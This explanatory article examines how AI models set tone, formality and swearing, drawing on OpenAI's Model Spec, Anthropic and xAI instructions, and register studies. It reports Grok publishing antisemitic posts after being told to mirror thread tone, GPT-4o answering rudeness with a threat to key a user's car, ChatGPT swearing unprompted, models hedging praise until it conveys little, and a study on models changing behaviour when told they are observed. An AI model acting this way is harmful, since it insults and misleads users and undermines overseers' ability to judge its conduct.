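OpenAI's guideline on formality, "Be suitably professional", asked the assistant to sound by default like a colleague rather than a close friend. It should be courteous and easy to understand without being stuffy. Users should also be able to show its replies to a co-worker, teacher or doctor. Bell calls such readers overhearers. There is no way to know in advance who they will be, so the assistant starts with language that wouldn't embarrass the user in front of them.

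Two of the sample exchanges show that one short message can be enough to change the model's tone. When a user writes "Hello.", the right reply is "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and the wrong one is "Yo! What's up?" with a grinning emoji. When a user writes "yooooooooo", OpenAI uses the same two replies with the labels swapped. A developer couldn't produce this behavior with a list of approved or forbidden phrases, because each reply is right in one exchange and wrong in the other.

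OpenAI was stricter about swearing, which it wanted only in clearly appropriate contexts. Its example was a request for rap lyrics about cats with "fuck" in every line. The approved reply began "If you fuck with my cats, you better pray". In the rejected reply, the model refused to use the word and offered a clean version. SweEval would have counted the approved reply as a failure.

Other examples dealt with how far to follow the user. One user writes "girlllllll GUESS WHAT" and then announces a place at law school. The approved answer, "Yessss congrats!", copies the excitement and the stretched spelling but doesn't call the user "girl". OpenAI didn't comment on that omission, but it seems a good choice, since using the word would imply a friendship the assistant doesn't have. A model can also adopt a user's way of talking without taking their side. When another user complains of being grounded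 for coming home 15 minutes late, one rejected reply says "parents can be such drama sometimes lol" and suggests sneaking out of the window. The tone suits the user well enough, but the advice is inappropriate, and OpenAI rejected the reply for undermining responsibility.

Most of these examples are easy to judge, such as "yooooooooo" or a request for a specific swearword. Cases in between are harder, such as a user who writes "God damn this spreadsheet" at work. The examples don't show whether that user wants sympathy in a casual tone or is also giving the model permission to swear.

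### Swearwords, slurs and accents

OpenAI put hateful content about protected groups, including demeaning slurs, under a root-level rule that no user or developer can change, with an exception for analysis and education. In another sample request, a user asks for "original and hilarious" racist jokes. As with the request for rap lyrics, the user wants offensive words for fun, but the approved reply declines to insult people for their race and offers other jokes. A playful tone doesn't make the racist jokes acceptable, because the people they insult aren't in the conversation and haven't agreed to anything.

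Consent matters more for ordinary insults. A user who asks for a "roast", a string of comic insults about themselves, should generally get one. The user's request outranks OpenAI's policy against abuse, and the user is the target of the insults.

Even the root-level rule doesn't ban particular words. It makes an exception for analysis and education, so a student can ask how a slur acquired its meaning, and a model may need to print the word to answer properly. Nobody can switch the rule off, but the model still has to judge whether a text is hateful. The poem in which a gay man greets his friends with the f-slur is therefore still open to interpretation.

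OpenAI treated dialect more cautiously than register in its guidance for voice conversations. An assistant should be willing to speak in any accent, but only when the user explicitly asks. If someone with no stated preference asks about Mount Everest, the assistant shouldn't switch to a Nepalese accent. If the user then requests one, only the accent should change. OpenAI rejected a reply that added "Yes, my friend!" and a mention of brave sherpas. It also rejected an explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent that brought in a tortilla factory, and a flat refusal to do the Mexican accent.

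This caution makes sense because a casual reply to "yooooooooo" responds to a register the user chose, whereas an assistant that changes its accent is usually responding to a guess about who the user is. Beebe's Thai speakers made the same mistake. The guideline against unprompted personal comments rules out a similar guess, so an assistant that can see a user in traditional clothing shouldn't suggest recipes from the culture it infers.

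### The rewrite of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is retiring most of the detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The company also added a section on using context and a default of following relevant social norms.

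In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts and finds the chain of command, which sets the levels of authority, essentially unchanged. Guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override. Under the new section on context, the model should use what it knows of a user's history without generalising too far from it. This matters for register because people's tastes vary with the occasion. For example, someone who swore about football last month may now want help with a condolence letter.

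In March, OpenAI gave a reason for relying less on written detail. It said that some policies existed to make up for models that couldn't yet work out the right behaviour. Models need fewer such rules as they improve. But OpenAI also argued in that post that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, and the retired examples were useful for that. Anyone who wrote "Hello." and got "Yo!" could look up the exchange in the old text and see that the model was wrong. It is harder to check a reply against "Style should adapt to what people prefer".

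Mowshowitz objects instead that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model or the reader what to do in hard cases. The old greetings had the same weakness. A few borderline examples of tone would probably be more useful than either set.

### What Anthropic and xAI told their models

Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, users can also ask for crude language and for blunt or harsh feedback. Companies that build products on Claude can change more of its defaults than users can, and can restrict what users may change. Anthropic wants Claude to scrutinise requests to loosen its behaviour more than requests to be more careful, so a user who wants clean language should get it without argument.

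Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. But Anthropic's instructions on swearing were more specific than OpenAI's. The system prompt (the instructions that come before every conversation) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 told Claude not to curse unless the user asked it to or cursed a lot, and even then to do so sparingly. "A lot" is vague, but it rules out treating a single swear word as permission. OpenAI's phrase "clearly appropriate contexts" covers more situations and leaves the model to decide how much swearing by the user is enough.

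xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, showed in July 2025 how badly an instruction to match the audience can go wrong. It had told the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X to reflect the tone and language of the post, and not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. Grok went on to publish antisemitic posts, some of them praising Hitler. In its apology, xAI blamed these instructions, among others, and explained that they had led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread even when those were hateful. Adapting to an audience is safe only within limits that the audience can't change, and OpenAI's root level was meant to set them.

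Microsoft also published a rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

### Users under 18

OpenAI's system level exists partly so that the company can vary its rules with a user's age. OpenAI describes its Under-18 Principles as safeguards added to its other hard rules, which users and developers can't override. When it introduced the principles in December 2025, it described the register it wanted by asking its models to treat teenagers like teenagers, neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults.

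Anthropic requires users of its own chat app to be adults, but some children use it anyway. The Opus 4.5 system prompt told Claude to keep a conversation friendly and suitable for young people if it suspected the user was a minor. The constitution adds that Claude shouldn't assume someone is young on inconclusive evidence.

Stretched spellings, slang and complaints about being grounded suggest that a user would like a relaxed reply, but they are also weak signs that the user is a teenager. A model that treats them only as a reason to be casual may start swearing with a 14-year-old. A casual but clean reply suits both a teenager and an adult who writes like one, so the model often doesn't need to work out the user's age.

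### ChatGPT swears first

In August 2026, people noticed ChatGPT using swearwords they hadn't used themselves. Graham Barlow, an editor, describes one such chat, about the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*. He had used expressions such as "God damn" and strongly criticised some of the characters. ChatGPT then used the f-word to stress how awful one character's actions were. *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, a Jordan News summary of a Business Insider report, describes a recipe with an expletive in the line about thinly sliced green onions.

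The cues in Barlow's chat could have overridden the default. Avoiding swearwords was only a guideline, and OpenAI had said that contextual cues, background knowledge or a user's history could override a guideline. A chat about a television series calls for a casual tone. "God damn" suggests that the user doesn't mind some swearing, and their strong opinions suggest that they would like an equally strong response. Together, these cues may lead a model to stop applying the default.

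If that is what happened, the model applied the guidance badly. OpenAI wanted swearing only where it was clearly appropriate, and a mild swear word doesn't make a much stronger one clearly appropriate.

Nobody has confirmed the cause, and OpenAI declined to comment. Barlow notes that OpenAI had updated the Spec that week, and thinks the guideline may explain the swearing. But the October 2025 version already contained the passages Barlow cites, including one in which a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing. Those passages can't explain why the complaints began in August. New wording also has no effect on a model until OpenAI trains or instructs it differently, and OpenAI says that training may lag behind the Spec.

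The complaints also came around the time OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna as the default for free users. OpenAI had also been trying to make ChatGPT more conversational, and more swearing could be a side effect of that. Both explanations fit the timing better than the Spec does, but the timing is the only evidence for either.

Users disagreed about whether ChatGPT was copying them. Alexis Boger told Business Insider that it had begun to mirror her "profanity-laced style", and that the swearing later tapered off. Вильтовский, in *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* ("ChatGPT has started swearing"), quotes a Reddit user who ruled out imitation because they never swore. Strong feelings in the conversation also don't easily explain the green onions example, unless the user had been swearing earlier. Because people share screenshots of surprising replies and not of ordinary ones, these accounts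 can't show how often ChatGPT swore.

Models also swear for reasons unrelated to the user's tone. In TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026), Connor Frank, who wrote Vals's report on the subject, says that models swear when they are stuck, and mostly to themselves. That might explain swearing in a model's working notes, but it would hardly explain swearing in a recipe.

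### How sure a model should be before it swears

Barlow's chat is a good test of how much evidence a model should need before it swears. As with a word filter, that depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Holding back a welcome swearword usually does little harm, because a casual reply without it ("He's vile, isn't he?") gives the user nearly as much. If an unwelcome swearword does twice as much harm as holding back a welcome one, the model should be more than 67 per cent sure that the user would welcome it.

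Suppose 5 per cent of people in casual chats would like the assistant to use the f-word. Each cue multiplies the odds that a given user is one of them. All the numbers are invented.

| Evidence in the conversation | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the user would welcome the word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| Strong opinions about a character | 2 | 10% |
| "God damn" | 3 | 14% |
| Both | 6 | 24% |
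| The user has written "fuck" several times | 50 | 72% |

The row for both cues treats them as independent. People who rant about a character are probably also more inclined to say "God damn", so the real figure would be lower than 24 per cent. Even 24 per cent is far below 67, so the user's own use of the word is much better evidence than hints about mood.

The starting figure matters too. If a quarter of users liked the assistant to swear, the same two cues would raise the probability to the threshold. That may be true of some groups. An Australian Reddit user told Business Insider that the new style made conversations feel much more natural, and Barlow enjoyed it as well. But a model that swore more with Australians would have to guess who was Australian, and would offend Australians who disliked it.

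An assistant should sometimes swear before the user does, when the task calls for it. A user who asks for a realistic pirate or a scene in a barracks has implicitly asked for that language. When the assistant is speaking for itself, it should usually wait, since the user can swear or ask it to at any time, and one remark is enough. Swearing too early is worse than waiting, especially in something like a recipe, which people read aloud or send to family.

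An assistant that waits for the user's lead can still answer "God damn" with "damn", and can be as scathing about a villain as the user is, but it should avoid stronger words than the user has used. Only the user's own words should count towards that limit. Someone who pastes in an abusive email from their boss hasn't chosen its language, and OpenAI already gives instructions in quoted text no authority.

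The default has to cover whom the assistant's swearing is aimed at as well as how strong it is, because a limit based on the strength of the user's words isn't enough if the user is hostile. A user who curses "this fucking printer" may be glad to hear the assistant curse it too, but the assistant shouldn't return the insult if a user calls it a fucking idiot. Euronews (2026) describes a study at Lancaster University in which an older model, GPT-4o, answered continued rudeness with rudeness and eventually wrote "I swear I'll key your fucking car". OpenAI replied that this model is no longer available.

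## How well models adjust to audience and occasion

A written default that leaves tone to the model's judgement works only if that judgement is good. Researchers have tested three abilities that this judgement depends on. A model has to recognise what a way of writing conveys, for example that "c u tonite" is casual. It has to write in a particular style when asked, and choose a suitable style when nobody has mentioned one.

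A model can have one of these abilities without the others. An assistant that writes a good condolence letter on request may still answer a bereaved user in an impersonal, technical tone. Choosing the right tone without being told matters most in ordinary use, because few people tell a chatbot what tone they want. It is also the hardest ability to test, because researchers must first decide which tone is right.

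### Recognising what a style conveys

*Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) compares how people and models judge unusual spelling. Both were shown pairs of tweets that differed in one word, such as "Not sure but nvr mind" and "Not sure but never mind", covering seven common types of spelling variation. They scored each tweet's formality and its writer's carefulness from 0 to 100 and guessed the writer's age. The two tweets in a pair meant the same thing, so any difference between their ratings had to come from the spelling.

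The models' ratings generally correlated strongly with people's, but a model that rated every tweet 20 points more formal than people did would still correlate perfectly with them. Nguyen and Rosseel found notable differences in how the two sets of ratings were spread, and agreement varied with the type of spelling. Correlations were higher when the prompt followed the human instructions more closely, so part of the gap may come from how researchers worded the prompt.

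Readers also judge writers unfairly by their style, and models reproduce some of these judgments. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), people and six models rated emails written in Japanese by native speakers and learners. All six models gave the learners lower ratings for fluency, status and solidarity (a measure of social closeness). The estimated gap in fluency ratings was 1.11 points for people and 0.95 for GPT-5.4, and the gap in status ratings was 0.57 for people and 0.62 for GPT-5.4.

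A lower fluency rating may be accurate, but a lower status rating is a judgement about the writer. Unlike the human raters, the models also rated learners differently according to their native language. When the models explained their ratings, they hardly ever mentioned the writer's competence, so a developer who read only the explanations could miss the bias. A model that can predict how readers will take a learner's email can help the learner revise it, but the same associations would do harm if an employer used the model to sort job applications.

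### Writing in a register on request

In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models can reproduce five registers. They collected human texts from before the release of ChatGPT and turned background information about each one into a prompt, without quoting the text itself. The prompt for a news story gave a one-sentence summary, and the prompt for a conversation included the speakers and the topic. Seven models with public weights then wrote texts for the same situations.

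A program counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in every text, using a list that Douglas Biber published in 1988. It includes past-tense verbs, for example, and nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". The researchers then compared whole collections of texts with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from the similarity of two texts, which is 1 if their feature counts are identical and approaches 0 as they diverge. The measure combines three averages of this similarity:

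MMD² = (human with human) + (model with model) − 2 × (human with model)

Suppose the average similarity is 0.50 between two human texts, 0.60 between two model texts, and 0.45 between a human text and a model text. The result is 0.50 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.20. If the model's texts had the same mix of features as the human ones, all three averages would be equal and the result would be 0. A model can't do well by writing every text in one typical human style, because its texts would be too similar to one another.

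Two samples of human texts differ a little by chance. With 600 texts in each sample, this difference rarely exceeded about 0.0025 in any register. Every model differed from the human texts by more than that in every register, but which model was closest varied by register.

| Register | Human texts | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Transcripts of everyday talk | Qwen 3 |
| Academic prose | Introductions to conference papers | Apertus 70B |
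| Instructions | wikiHow articles | Apertus 70B |
| Fiction | Stories from an online writing forum | Qwen 3 |
| News | BBC articles | Qwen 3 |

Conversation was much harder for the models than wikiHow instructions. Their dialogue was less "involved" than real talk, meaning it had fewer of the features typical of face-to-face speech. In all five registers, the models used longer words than people did, and in four, their texts varied less. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. Larger models were not reliably better. The Qwen models with 8 and 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) beat models with 70 billion.

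The test measures how closely a text resembles human writing, not how suitable it is. Instructions that vary less than wikiHow's may be easier to follow, and a text could match human writing on all 67 features and still be insulting. But the results show that describing a situation to these models was not enough to make them write as people do in that situation.

A model also struggled to be curt in Nguyen, Fu and colleagues' *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026). People and models played a human resources officer writing emails about five awkward situations. In one, the officer had to refuse a new employee a private office without dampening their enthusiasm for the job. Most of the models' emails were formal and empathetic, while people's varied much more.

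The researchers then asked a fairly small model, Qwen 3 30B, to rewrite model emails with as little formality and empathy as possible. It failed until they gave it human examples. Even then, curt human emails were far less predictable to the model than its own, with a perplexity of 10.8 against 2.4. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token. Warmth is a reasonable default at work, but a customer whose complaints have gone unanswered may need to write a colder letter.

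### Caricatures of class

A person's style also reflects their social group. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 YouTube captions from communities they classed as lower or upper in socioeconomic status. They gave the first 25 words of each text to Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen 3 and GPT-5, and asked the models to complete it. They then compared the completions with the real ones on 94 features, including Biber's 67 and measures such as text length and word concreteness.

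One prompt asked for a completion, another asked the model to keep the same style, tone and diction, and a third also named the writer's socioeconomic status. Asking for the same style made little difference, and naming the status made more, but often in the wrong way. All four models exaggerated the difference in word length between the groups. Mistral and Qwen wrote longer Reddit posts for the upper group, although real members of that group wrote shorter ones. Bassignana and colleagues describe the results as often "approximation or caricature".

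The researchers inferred status from what people discussed, putting posts about poverty and frugality in the lower group and posts about hobbies such as golf and sailing in the upper one. Some people will be in the wrong group, and some of the differences may come from topic rather than status. The differences were also small. On a standard measure of reading difficulty, expressed in years of American schooling, the Reddit posts averaged 7.04 for the lower group and 7.18 for the upper, so a model that wrote the same way for both would be only slightly off on that measure.

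The exaggeration is therefore more worrying than the lack of adjustment. A developer who tells a model its users' social class may get a stereotype of how those users write.

### Honorifics in six relationships

Japanese makes some of these choices easier to check, because its honorific forms mark the relationship between writer and reader. Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025), in *JaSocial*, designed a test around 1,200 emails, with 200 for each of six relationships:

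- teacher to student
- employee to subordinate
- student to professor
- employee to superior
- student to friend
- employee to colleague

The team labelled each sentence by its purpose, such as apologising or requesting, and its level of politeness. In one email, a student who has forgotten the homework asks a friend for help. The subject line is "Homework, help!!!" and every sentence is informal. A student who needed the same information from a professor would use mostly humble forms, which lower the writer in relation to the reader.

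To score a model's email, the program uses trained classifiers to estimate which relationship the email implies, what share of its sentences serves each purpose, and how often it uses each kind of honorific. It compares these estimates with what is typical for the relationship, converts each comparison to a score between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average. This average can hide the mistake that a reader would notice first. For example, if an email to a professor scores 0.9 for the relationship, 0.9 for the purposes and 0.3 for the honorifics, equal weights give it a total of 0.7, although the professor might find it rude.

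In *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* (2026), Liu and colleagues presented the completed test and concluded that current models still have trouble with cultural nuance.

### Choosing a style unprompted

In all these writing tests, the prompt described the task or the setting. In *Know Your Place*, Tian, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared how models respond when they are told about the user with how they respond when they have only the user's message. They had a model rewrite 500 neutral Chinese questions in the voices of eight types of user, which produced 4,000 messages. The types differed in power over the assistant, emotional intensity and expertise. For example, a complaint about something bought from a livestream became a tearful message about a pot that was giving off smoke in one version and a demand for a solution within half an hour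 in another.

GPT-5.2 then judged each message without being told the intended type, and the researchers kept only those it classified correctly. Human annotators removed any that still seemed implausible or ambiguous. GPT-4o and five Chinese models answered every message twice, once with the message alone and once with added instructions. Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the user. The table averages the results for the six models.

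| Type of user | Message alone | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Panicking novice | 3.34 | 4.69 |
| Angry client | 1.75 | 4.26 |
| Humble student | 3.11 | 4.67 |
| Curt boss | 3.53 | 4.79 |
| Desperate expert | 2.20 | 4.45 |
| Angry director | 3.32 | 3.86 |
| Academic peer | 3.64 | 4.86 |
| Cold interviewer | 2.89 | 3.58 |

Over all eight types, the average rose from 2.97 to 4.39. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary social skill but don't use it spontaneously. However, the instructions both described the user and told the model how to respond. Scores may have risen because the model no longer had to infer who was writing, or because it no longer had to choose how to respond. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no condition that described the user without recommending a response.

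The scoring rules are also debatable. They require an unconditional apology to the angry client and penalise any explanation of what went wrong. Many angry customers would want to know why their order was wrong, so part of the largest gap in the table may come from a narrow idea of a good reply. In the paper's example of a good response to panic, a user who says their heart is stopping receives warm reassurance that it is only anxiety. The tone may suit someone who is panicking, but the reassurance could be fatal if they are having a heart attack.

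Tian and colleagues' scores don't support their claim that the models failed most with powerful users. Instructions raised scores by an average of 1.25 points for the four powerful user types and 1.60 for the others. Emotion made a clearer difference, with average gains of 1.66 points for the emotional types and 1.18 for the calm ones.

The models also adjusted to the user's style when they had only the message. Their replies to the curt boss were less than a third as long as those to the humble student. Without instructions, Kimi K2 averaged 4.05 and GPT-4o averaged 2.23, so not all models choose poorly when unprompted. The researchers also tested Grok 4 and Llama 3.1 70B and found similar gains, but the Llama figures are unreliable because some of the averages are below 1, the lowest mark on the scale.

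Even with these faults, the study is good evidence that instructions can greatly change how well a model's reply meets a given standard. A company that knows its customers can write instructions that describe the situation and the kind of reply it wants. A general assistant has to infer these from the user's message.

### Too much convergence or too little

Speakers who adapt well usually move only part of the way towards the other person's style. Tian and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that models adapt too much. Terra Blevins and colleagues found that models adapt strongly to the style of the people they talk to, sometimes more than other people would. Eric Mayor found that models keep moving closer to the other person's style as a conversation goes on, whereas people alternate between moving closer and moving away.

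In the socioeconomic study, models were continuing someone else's text and should have copied its style exactly, but they hardly followed it even when the prompt asked them to. This seems to show the opposite, but the task was different from answering a message, where the respondent has a style of their own to keep. A model may therefore imitate too much when replying to a person, even if it imitates too little when writing as them.

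The Chinese experiment shows why a closer match isn't always a better one. Tian and colleagues measured how similar the user and the model were in their use of function words, such as pronouns. If u is the share of a type of word in the user's message and m its share in the reply, the match is

1 − |u − m| / (u + m)

If pronouns are 10 per cent of the user's words and 6 per cent of the model's, the match is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. The researchers averaged this over several types of word. Adding instructions raised the average match with the angry client from 0.61 to 0.73, but lowered the match with the curt boss from 0.34 to 0.28. Gemini's scores rose in both cases. The figures for the curt boss are rough, because very short messages contain few function words, but the match with the academic peer also fell while the score rose. The study had no human replies for comparison, so it can't show whether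 the models converged too much or too little.

### What people's preferences measure

Developers often judge a model's style by asking people which of two replies they prefer. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, found that people can prefer a model's replies even when the model uses politeness differently from people.

In their first experiment, models gave feedback on performances such as a piano recital by choosing among eight options, which combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.75 with those people had made in an earlier study, compared with 0.11 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Like people, the better models often said "wasn't terrible" about a bad performance when they had to be both kind and informative. But they sometimes kept softening the verdict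 when their only goal was to inform.

In the second experiment, 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote feedback in their own words. Evaluators preferred the model's reply to the person's in 66 per cent of trials. The figure was 72 per cent when the goal was to be informative and 58 per cent when the scenario gave no goal.

The researchers then classified the politeness strategies in all 1,248 replies. As performances improved, people relied less on hedging and other forms of negative politeness, which keep a respectful distance, and more on compliments and warmth. The models also became warmer, but they still used more distancing language than people did, even in praise. For example, a person might say "I love this" where a model says it "seems reasonably strong".

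When the evaluators compared two model replies written for different goals, they chose the one that fitted the stated goal 75 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for human replies. The models' feedback also fitted the quality of the performance slightly better than the human feedback did. The preference ratings therefore measured some real competence, not only niceness. The human replies were a modest standard to beat, though, because crowdworkers have little reason to take trouble over feedback for an imaginary pianist.

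But the ratings did not reflect the hedging. Preferred and rejected replies used similar politeness strategies, and Zhao and Hawkins could not determine why evaluators chose the replies they did. The evaluators were also judging feedback on someone else's work, and faint praise such as "reasonably strong" may sound tactful to an onlooker but disappointing to the pianist.

Excessive hedging is a harder problem because its harm appears only over many replies. In an invented example, half of a writer's drafts are weak. A colleague hedges about 80 per cent of the weak drafts and 10 per cent of the strong ones, while a model hedges about 80 per cent of the weak drafts and 60 per cent of the strong ones. A hedge from the colleague raises the probability that a draft is weak from 50 to 89 per cent, but a hedge from the model raises it only to 57 per cent, so the writer learns very little from it.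 Each of the model's replies may sound pleasant, and an evaluator who reads them one at a time can't notice how little the hedges convey.

Using models as evaluators doesn't remove the problem. In the human resources experiment, GPT-4o passed 54 per cent of the emails by the best model and 23.5 per cent of those by people. When ten models later judged the emails, the stronger ones favoured subtler messages. They disliked emails that reminded the new employee of their higher salary when refusing the office, which weaker judges liked. The stronger judges' choices seem better here, and they agreed with one another more. But the researchers compared the judges with one another and with their own view of tact, and didn't ask the people who would receive such emails. If companies use these models to screen messages, staff may learn to write what the models favour.

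Preference ratings help researchers find replies that people will like. To check whether a model's polite replies convey the intended verdict, researchers also need to ask recipients what they think the replies mean.

### Swearing in the working notes

In Vals's November 2026 count of swearwords, 14 of the 102 models swore, mostly in their working notes on tasks they were failing. People often do the same, and an engineer who curses at a broken program may then write the client a polite email about it. If a model swears in its notes and stays polite in its answers, it may be adjusting to the reader.

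A simpler explanation is that a model swears in its notes but not in its answers without using any information about who is reading. Programmers swear in comments and forum posts when their code fails, and models learn from such text in pretraining. A model could then swear in its notes after a failure because frustrated language often follows failure in that text. Further training could have removed swearing from its answers, since developers have more reason to discourage it there, where users see it, than in notes, which users may not see. The Vals figures fit both explanations.

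*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) comes closer to separating them, because it changed the supposed audience and kept the task the same. Four copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI is conscious, in 100 sessions of ten rounds each. A notice told them one of five things, each used in 20 sessions: that they were being evaluated by university researchers, by unnamed observers, or by an automated system; that researchers were an audience but weren't monitoring them; or that nobody was watching.

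The variety of the vocabulary rose between the first round and the last by 24.9 and 24.2 per cent in the two groups under human observation, 22.2 per cent under the automated system and 17.7 per cent with the passive audience. Differences this large among the five groups would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time.

The notice probably changed the debates, but it is less clear that it changed their register. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo measured variety as the number of different words divided by the total. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur. Messages for the passive audience were longer, averaging 1,239 characters, which may partly explain why their variety rose least. A text in any register can also use many different words, so the ratio is a weak measure of formality.

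Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also conclude that human observers affect the model more than automated ones do. The difference is only two or three percentage points, and the overall test doesn't show that those two groups differ. The paper also describes the notice about automated observers inconsistently, in one passage as announcing an AI auditor and in another as a reworded message that nobody is watching.

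The experiment shows that GPT-5.2 responds to an explicit statement about its audience. It doesn't show that the model infers its audience when nobody states it, which an assistant usually has to do. Even a clearer result wouldn't rule out copied patterns. People also learn from examples how to talk to different audiences, so it would be more useful to test whether a model applies what it has learned to an audience that is rare in its training data.

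Researchers could test this by giving the swearing models the same failing tasks and varying only who will read the working notes: nobody, another engineer, or the client's eight-year-old daughter. If the swearing stayed the same, failure alone would be the likely trigger. If it fell for the engineer and stopped for the child, the model would be using information about the reader. Researchers would also need to check whether the notes for the child used simpler words and explained more, because a model that only removed the swearing would have learned to avoid certain words, not to write for a child.

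## Training a model to match its user without overshooting

A developer who wants a model to write differently for an engineer than for a child has to train it to do so. Post-training is the obvious stage for this, but it seems mostly to teach a model one style for everybody. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, traced how this happens in ten series of models and then tried to train a small model to match its users' dialect without exaggerating it.

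They studied dialect and spelling more than politeness or swearing. But anyone who trains a model on register faces the same difficulty, because a model rewarded for matching its users may overdo it or start using the new style with people who never used it themselves.

### Measuring how far a model follows its user

Kou and colleagues wrote 287 requests and made several versions of each with the same content. In the AAE version of one request, a user can no longer afford theatre tickets for a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies", says that the budget "been canceled" and asks, "Do y'all have any tips?" The Standard English version uses "keeps", "has been" and "you" instead. Other versions were in British and Australian English, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, and in informal and formal Standard English.

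A program then counted dialect features in the models' replies. It skipped quotations and any run of four words that also occurred in the request, so a model got no credit for repeating "sister, who keep dragging". In the remaining text, the density of a dialect is

D = features used / (features used + places where the standard form appeared instead)

The convergence ratio (CR) compares the replies with the requests:

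CR = (D of replies to dialect requests − D of replies to their twins) / (D of dialect requests − D of their twins)

Suppose the dialect requests have a density of 0.40 and their twins 0, while the replies to them have densities of 0.06 and 0.02. The replies differ by 0.04 and the requests by 0.40, so the ratio is 0.10. Subtracting the density of the replies to the twins removes features the model would have used with anyone. For spelling, Singlish and Nigerian Pidgin, many replies had too few places to count, so the researchers used features per 100 words instead.

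Two models can both have a ratio of zero and still have learned different things, because one may be much closer than the other to answering in dialect. The researchers therefore also measured what each training stage did to the probabilities of two prepared replies. The replies had the same content, but one was in the user's dialect and the other in Standard English. Let g(request, reply) be the change that a training stage makes to the average log-probability of each token in a reply. The matching bonus (MB) is

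MB = [g(dialect request, dialect reply) − g(dialect request, standard reply)] − [g(standard request, dialect reply) − g(standard request, standard reply)]

For example, suppose that after an AAE request, training changes the AAE reply by −0.05 and the standard reply by +0.01, a difference of −0.06. After the Standard English request, the changes are −0.04 and +0.01, a difference of −0.05. The bonus is the first difference minus the second, or −0.01. Training has made the AAE reply less likely for both users, and the drop is slightly larger for the one who writes AAE.

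### One style for everyone

The ten series are unusual because their developers released a copy of the model after every stage of post-training, so each copy differs from the one before by a single stage. The table shows convergence ratios for one series, OLMo-2-7B.

| User's style | Before post-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
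| British spelling | 0.14–0.17 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Informal English | 0.02 or 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AAE | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first column gives more than one figure because the result before post-training depends on how the researchers lay out the request, which makes the effect of fine-tuning uncertain. The effect of preference training is clearer because the layout stays the same before and after it. Preference training lowered convergence to informal English in all ten series and to British spelling in nine.

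After preference training, OLMo-2-7B still adjusted to formal requests, with a ratio of 0.14. It therefore becomes more formal for users who write formally but hardly any less formal for those who write casually.

The models could still write in dialect. When the researchers told OLMo-2-7B to reply in AAE, it used AAE features at 57 per cent of the rate in real AAE text, compared with 1 per cent by default. Two other models reached 59 and 41 per cent. These figures measure how often the features appear, not whether an AAE speaker would find the reply natural.

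Five commercial chatbots almost never matched AAE, but their ratios for Nigerian Pidgin ranged from 0.12 for GPT-5.3 to 0.50 for Kimi K2.5. Post-training therefore doesn't have to remove every stigmatised variety from a model's replies.

### What preference training favoured

Despite these uniform replies, Kou and colleagues found that preference training gave a larger matching bonus to British and Australian spelling than to AAE and Singlish in all ten series, after adjusting for each reply's length and how probable it already was. The difference averaged 0.020 in log-probability per token, or about 2 per cent. For AAE, the bonus was negative in nine of the ten series.

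This result is less secure than "all ten" suggests. The researchers added this analysis after registering their predictions and planned analyses. The registered analysis found a difference in the expected direction in nine series, but could rule out chance in only two. Nine of the ten series also come from one developer, the Allen Institute for AI. However, of 14 further comparisons, nearly all on other developers' models, 12 went in the same direction and none clearly went in the other.

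There is probably a difference, but its cause is unclear. The prestigious varieties in the comparison differ from Standard American English mainly in spelling, while AAE and Singlish differ in grammar and vocabulary. Preference training may therefore penalise either low prestige or unusual grammar regardless of prestige. Developers probably did not teach the difference on purpose, because when the researchers checked preference data, their dialect detectors flagged fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts.

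Some of the registered predictions failed outright:

- Kou and colleagues expected preference training to widen the gap between how well models matched prestigious and stigmatised styles. The gap narrowed in all ten series, because the models matched nearly everything less. The order of the varieties was already there before post-training.
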